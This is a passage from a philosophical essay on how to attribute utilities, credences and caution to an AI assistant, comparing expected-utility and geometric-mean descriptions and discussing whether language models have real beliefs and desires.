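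These views fit how we attribute desires in ordinary life, where we can't inspect anyone's brain. They also support a reply to the Holmes example. If Holmes would protect Adler in every circumstance, whatever he had to give up, we seem to have little reason to say that he wants her in danger.

Elliott is sympathetic to preference functionalism but doubts that Savage's theorem and similar theorems support it well enough. Savage's theorem assigns credences only to events made up of states, such as the archive being online. It assigns none to "the assistant will search the archive" or "the user will get a full report", because these depend on what the assistant does. Some philosophers welcome this because they think agents can't have credences about actions they are still deciding on. Elliott argues that agents can, so the theorem leaves out some of their beliefs.

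Its utilities are also incomplete, because they apply only to outcomes that specify everything the agent cares about, while people also want less specific things, such as good weather or a pleased customer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has the same limit. Jeffrey's theory covers all kinds of propositions but fixes the numbers less tightly, and Elliott argues that relying on it creates other problems. Even if an agent satisfied all the axioms, the representing function would therefore describe its desires only partially at best.

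Uniqueness holds only relative to a decision rule, as Elliott also stresses, so an interpretationist needs a reason to interpret the assistant as maximising expected utility. The common practice of making an agent look as rational as possible doesn't provide one, because choices that are rational when we describe them with expected utility don't become irrational when we describe them with a geometric mean.

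### Utility as an inner cause

Realists hold that utility measures a state inside the agent that helps to cause its choices. One argument for this view is that other states can keep an agent's choices from reflecting what it wants. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. If we inferred their beliefs and desires from this choice alone, we might conclude that they think cockroaches are dangerous. Similarly, if a language model tends to answer "A" whatever the letter stands for, we could overestimate how much it wants whichever option has that label.

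If an agent's utilities are the real strengths of its desires, as realists hold, then the function that fits its choices could differ from its own utility function. To test whether the two match, we need to know what would make an internal state represent a utility of 0.8. Finding a matching number in a network would not prove much, because a network computes so many numbers that one could match by coincidence.

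The last step of a language model's computation illustrates this. As Keeling and Street explain, the network gives each token a score x, computes exp(x/T), where T is a setting called temperature, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. Suppose T is 1 and the tokens that stand for A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.8 and 0. Their exponentials are then 2.718, 2.226 and 1, so the network computes both the first and second rows of the table. To choose between them, we would have to discover what the network does with such numbers when it evaluates a gamble.

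### When two formulas describe the same agent

A realist can regard some rival formulas as different ways of describing the same mind. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares credence with length. We normally measure length so that joining two planks end to end adds their lengths. We could instead assign a plank of m metres the number 10^m, so that joining planks multiplies their numbers. Planks of one and two metres would get 10 and 100, and the joined plank would get 1,000. This notation would change how we write the laws of physics without changing the planks.

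The draft proposes a test for when two decision theories differ only in this way. For each component of one theory, such as utility, a fixed rule must translate its numbers into those of the corresponding component of the other. The translation must preserve all preferences, and the components must remain independent, so that any credences can go with any utilities. Zynda's credences pass, because we can translate p into 9p + 1 whatever the agent's utilities are. The draft concludes that his formula and the usual one represent the same credences.

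This is a reply to Zynda's suggestion that only shared properties are real. The two length scales do not share the property of adding up, but addition on the metre scale represents something real, and multiplication represents the same thing on the other scale.

The draft applies the test to credences, but our exponential utilities pass it too. The rule is exp, it works for any utilities and any credences, and it preserves every preference. The assistant's ratio of 80% is still there in the new notation, as a ratio of logarithms:

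[log 2.226 − log 1] / [log 2.718 − log 1] = 0.8.

On this view, the 71% figure comes from applying a calculation suited to one notation to numbers written in another. Even within the new notation, the figure depends on which utilities we start with. If we had started with 10, 8 and 0, which represent the assistant equally well, exp would have put B only 14% of the way from C to A.

State-dependent utilities fail the test. In the earlier example, the second version changed a full report's utility from 1 to 0.625 in one state and to 2.5 in the other, whereas a fixed rule would turn 1 into the same number in both states. The draft therefore counts the two versions as different psychologies.

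It also considers an agent whose unusual credences and attitude to risk cancel out. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.64 in an event with an 80% chance, but uses the square root of its credence as the decision weight. The weight is then √0.64 = 0.8. If the same pattern holds for every event, the assistant chooses exactly as an expected utility maximiser would. On the most natural reading, this assistant differs from one whose credences match the stated chances and who has no special attitude to risk, even though we have to assign both the same utilities.

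A similar possibility complicates the verdict on exponential utilities. The test treats the geometric mean as part of a theory's notation, but agents might differ in how cautiously they combine values, just as they differ in what they want. A theory of such agents would describe strength of desire and caution separately. One assistant might want a partial report 80% as much as a full one, relative to none, and have no caution. Another might want it 71% as much and be cautious. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would yield 0.8 for both, although they are different agents, and the second agent's 0.8 would combine its desire with its caution. So whether the last premise is true depends partly on whether the assistant has caution as a separate trait.

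### Do language models have credences and desires?

Philosophers have begun to ask whether language models have states of the kind that realists describe. Researchers often say that a model is, for example, 75% confident in an answer. They estimate this by asking the model how confident it is, repeating a question and counting how often it gives each answer, or reading the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Keeling and Street argue that these researchers generally mean to describe real mental states, since many of them want models to report their own confidence honestly. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive.

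Part of that evidence comes from probes that predict whether a statement is true from a model's activations. Keeling and Street point out that the activations could encode something other than belief, such as a desire whose strength happens to correlate with truth, or beliefs that do not come in degrees. A similar doubt applies to probes that predict which outcomes a model will choose, because the activations might encode a belief about which outcome people would favour.

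Keeling and Street also worry that the measurements depend on settings chosen by the user. Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, though its credences presumably stay the same. This matters less for utilities based on error rates. Suppose the assistant, answering with a single token at temperature 1, chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C 98% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers these frequencies to about 63% and 87.5% and exactly halves the log odds. In the logit model this changes only the unit of utility, and B's utility stays 78% of the way from C's to A's.

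Other sampling settings distort the frequencies more. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold. If that threshold is 95%, the assistant will always choose B over C, and the observer can no longer tell how far apart they are. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training and no threshold. Even then, they say, we lack an account of why the frequencies should reveal a model's credences.

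Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that a model must have both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act in order to have beliefs, desires and intentions. As evidence of internal representations, they cite a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could use probes on its activations to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that such internal states affect what models produce.

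Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about action less decisive. The main issue is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting some goal. Models' behaviour in games suggests that the outputs may be stable enough, but Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They also think that the question about action applies primarily to chatbots, whereas the question about representations applies to the underlying networks. This matters for the assistant, because the utilities fitted to a model's answers can change greatly with the character it is told to play. If nothing in the assistant counts as a desire, u may still represent its choices, but a realist would say that it has no utility function of its own.

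An agent could also have many desires without having one consistent set of utilities. Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), points out that accounts of agency based on patterns of behaviour already require some coherence, because an observer can't find a goal in behaviour that constantly undermines itself. Accounts based on real internal representations don't require it, since an agent could represent two goals and sometimes sacrifice the first to the second, then do the reverse a moment later. Shea argues that these accounts should therefore add mechanisms that make an agent trade off its goals in a fairly stable way, and that an agent needs such mechanisms more as its ways of pursuing goals become more complex.

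For a behaviourist, an assistant whose choices violate the axioms badly enough has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. For a realist, the assistant may still want a full report more than a partial one, and may even have definite strengths of desire, but lack a mechanism that combines them consistently. Finding an internal value for each outcome also wouldn't show that the assistant uses those values in the same way when it compares reports and when it compares gambles.

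### Evidence that could favour one formula

A simpler rule can require a more complicated utility function, so expected utility isn't clearly the simpler description, even though averaging is familiar and convenient. For example, the assistant that ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of the number of sources can be described as taking expected values of the logarithms of those numbers, or as taking geometric means of the numbers themselves.

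Riskless choices could also support one description over the other. Suppose this assistant always treats one extra source as worth exactly one extra minute of waiting, so that sources minus minutes ranks all sure options. Suppose also that the geometric mean of that quantity ranks all lotteries. The expected utility description fits the same choices equally well, with the logarithm of sources minus minutes as the utility. But the geometric mean description uses sources minus minutes itself, in which the benefit of sources and the burden of waiting add up. Someone who thinks strengths of desire should combine this way has a reason to prefer that description, while others can keep the logarithm.

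*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* notes that multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results is only one way to produce preferences that maximise expected utility. A slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths proportional to their logarithms, and we still say that it multiplies. So finding logarithms or exponentials inside the assistant would not by itself show that it follows a different rule.

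Finding a part of the network that controls caution separately from desire would be more informative. Changing the network might reveal one, but testing u on new lotteries can't, because the rival formulas make the same predictions about all of them. Suppose experimenters find an intervention on the activations that seems to remove caution. If the assistant had been taking geometric means of 2.718, 2.226 and 1, it should now take ordinary averages of them, so the chance of A that matches B should fall from 80% to 71%. An outcome that used to match a 50% chance of A has value exp(0.5) ≈ 1.649, so its matching chance should fall to (1.649 − 1)/(2.718 − 1) ≈ 38%.

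The experimenters could use the first result only to estimate how cautious the assistant had been, since a different degree of caution would have produced a different fall. They could then use that estimate to predict the second result. The assistant should also still satisfy independence, which it would not if the intervention had instead distorted its decision weights. If the intervention had changed how much the assistant wanted every outcome, it would be a strange coincidence for all those desires to change according to one formula. The better explanation would be that the assistant had been cautious and had wanted partial reports less than the figure of 0.8 implied, even though that figure correctly predicted all its choices before the intervention.
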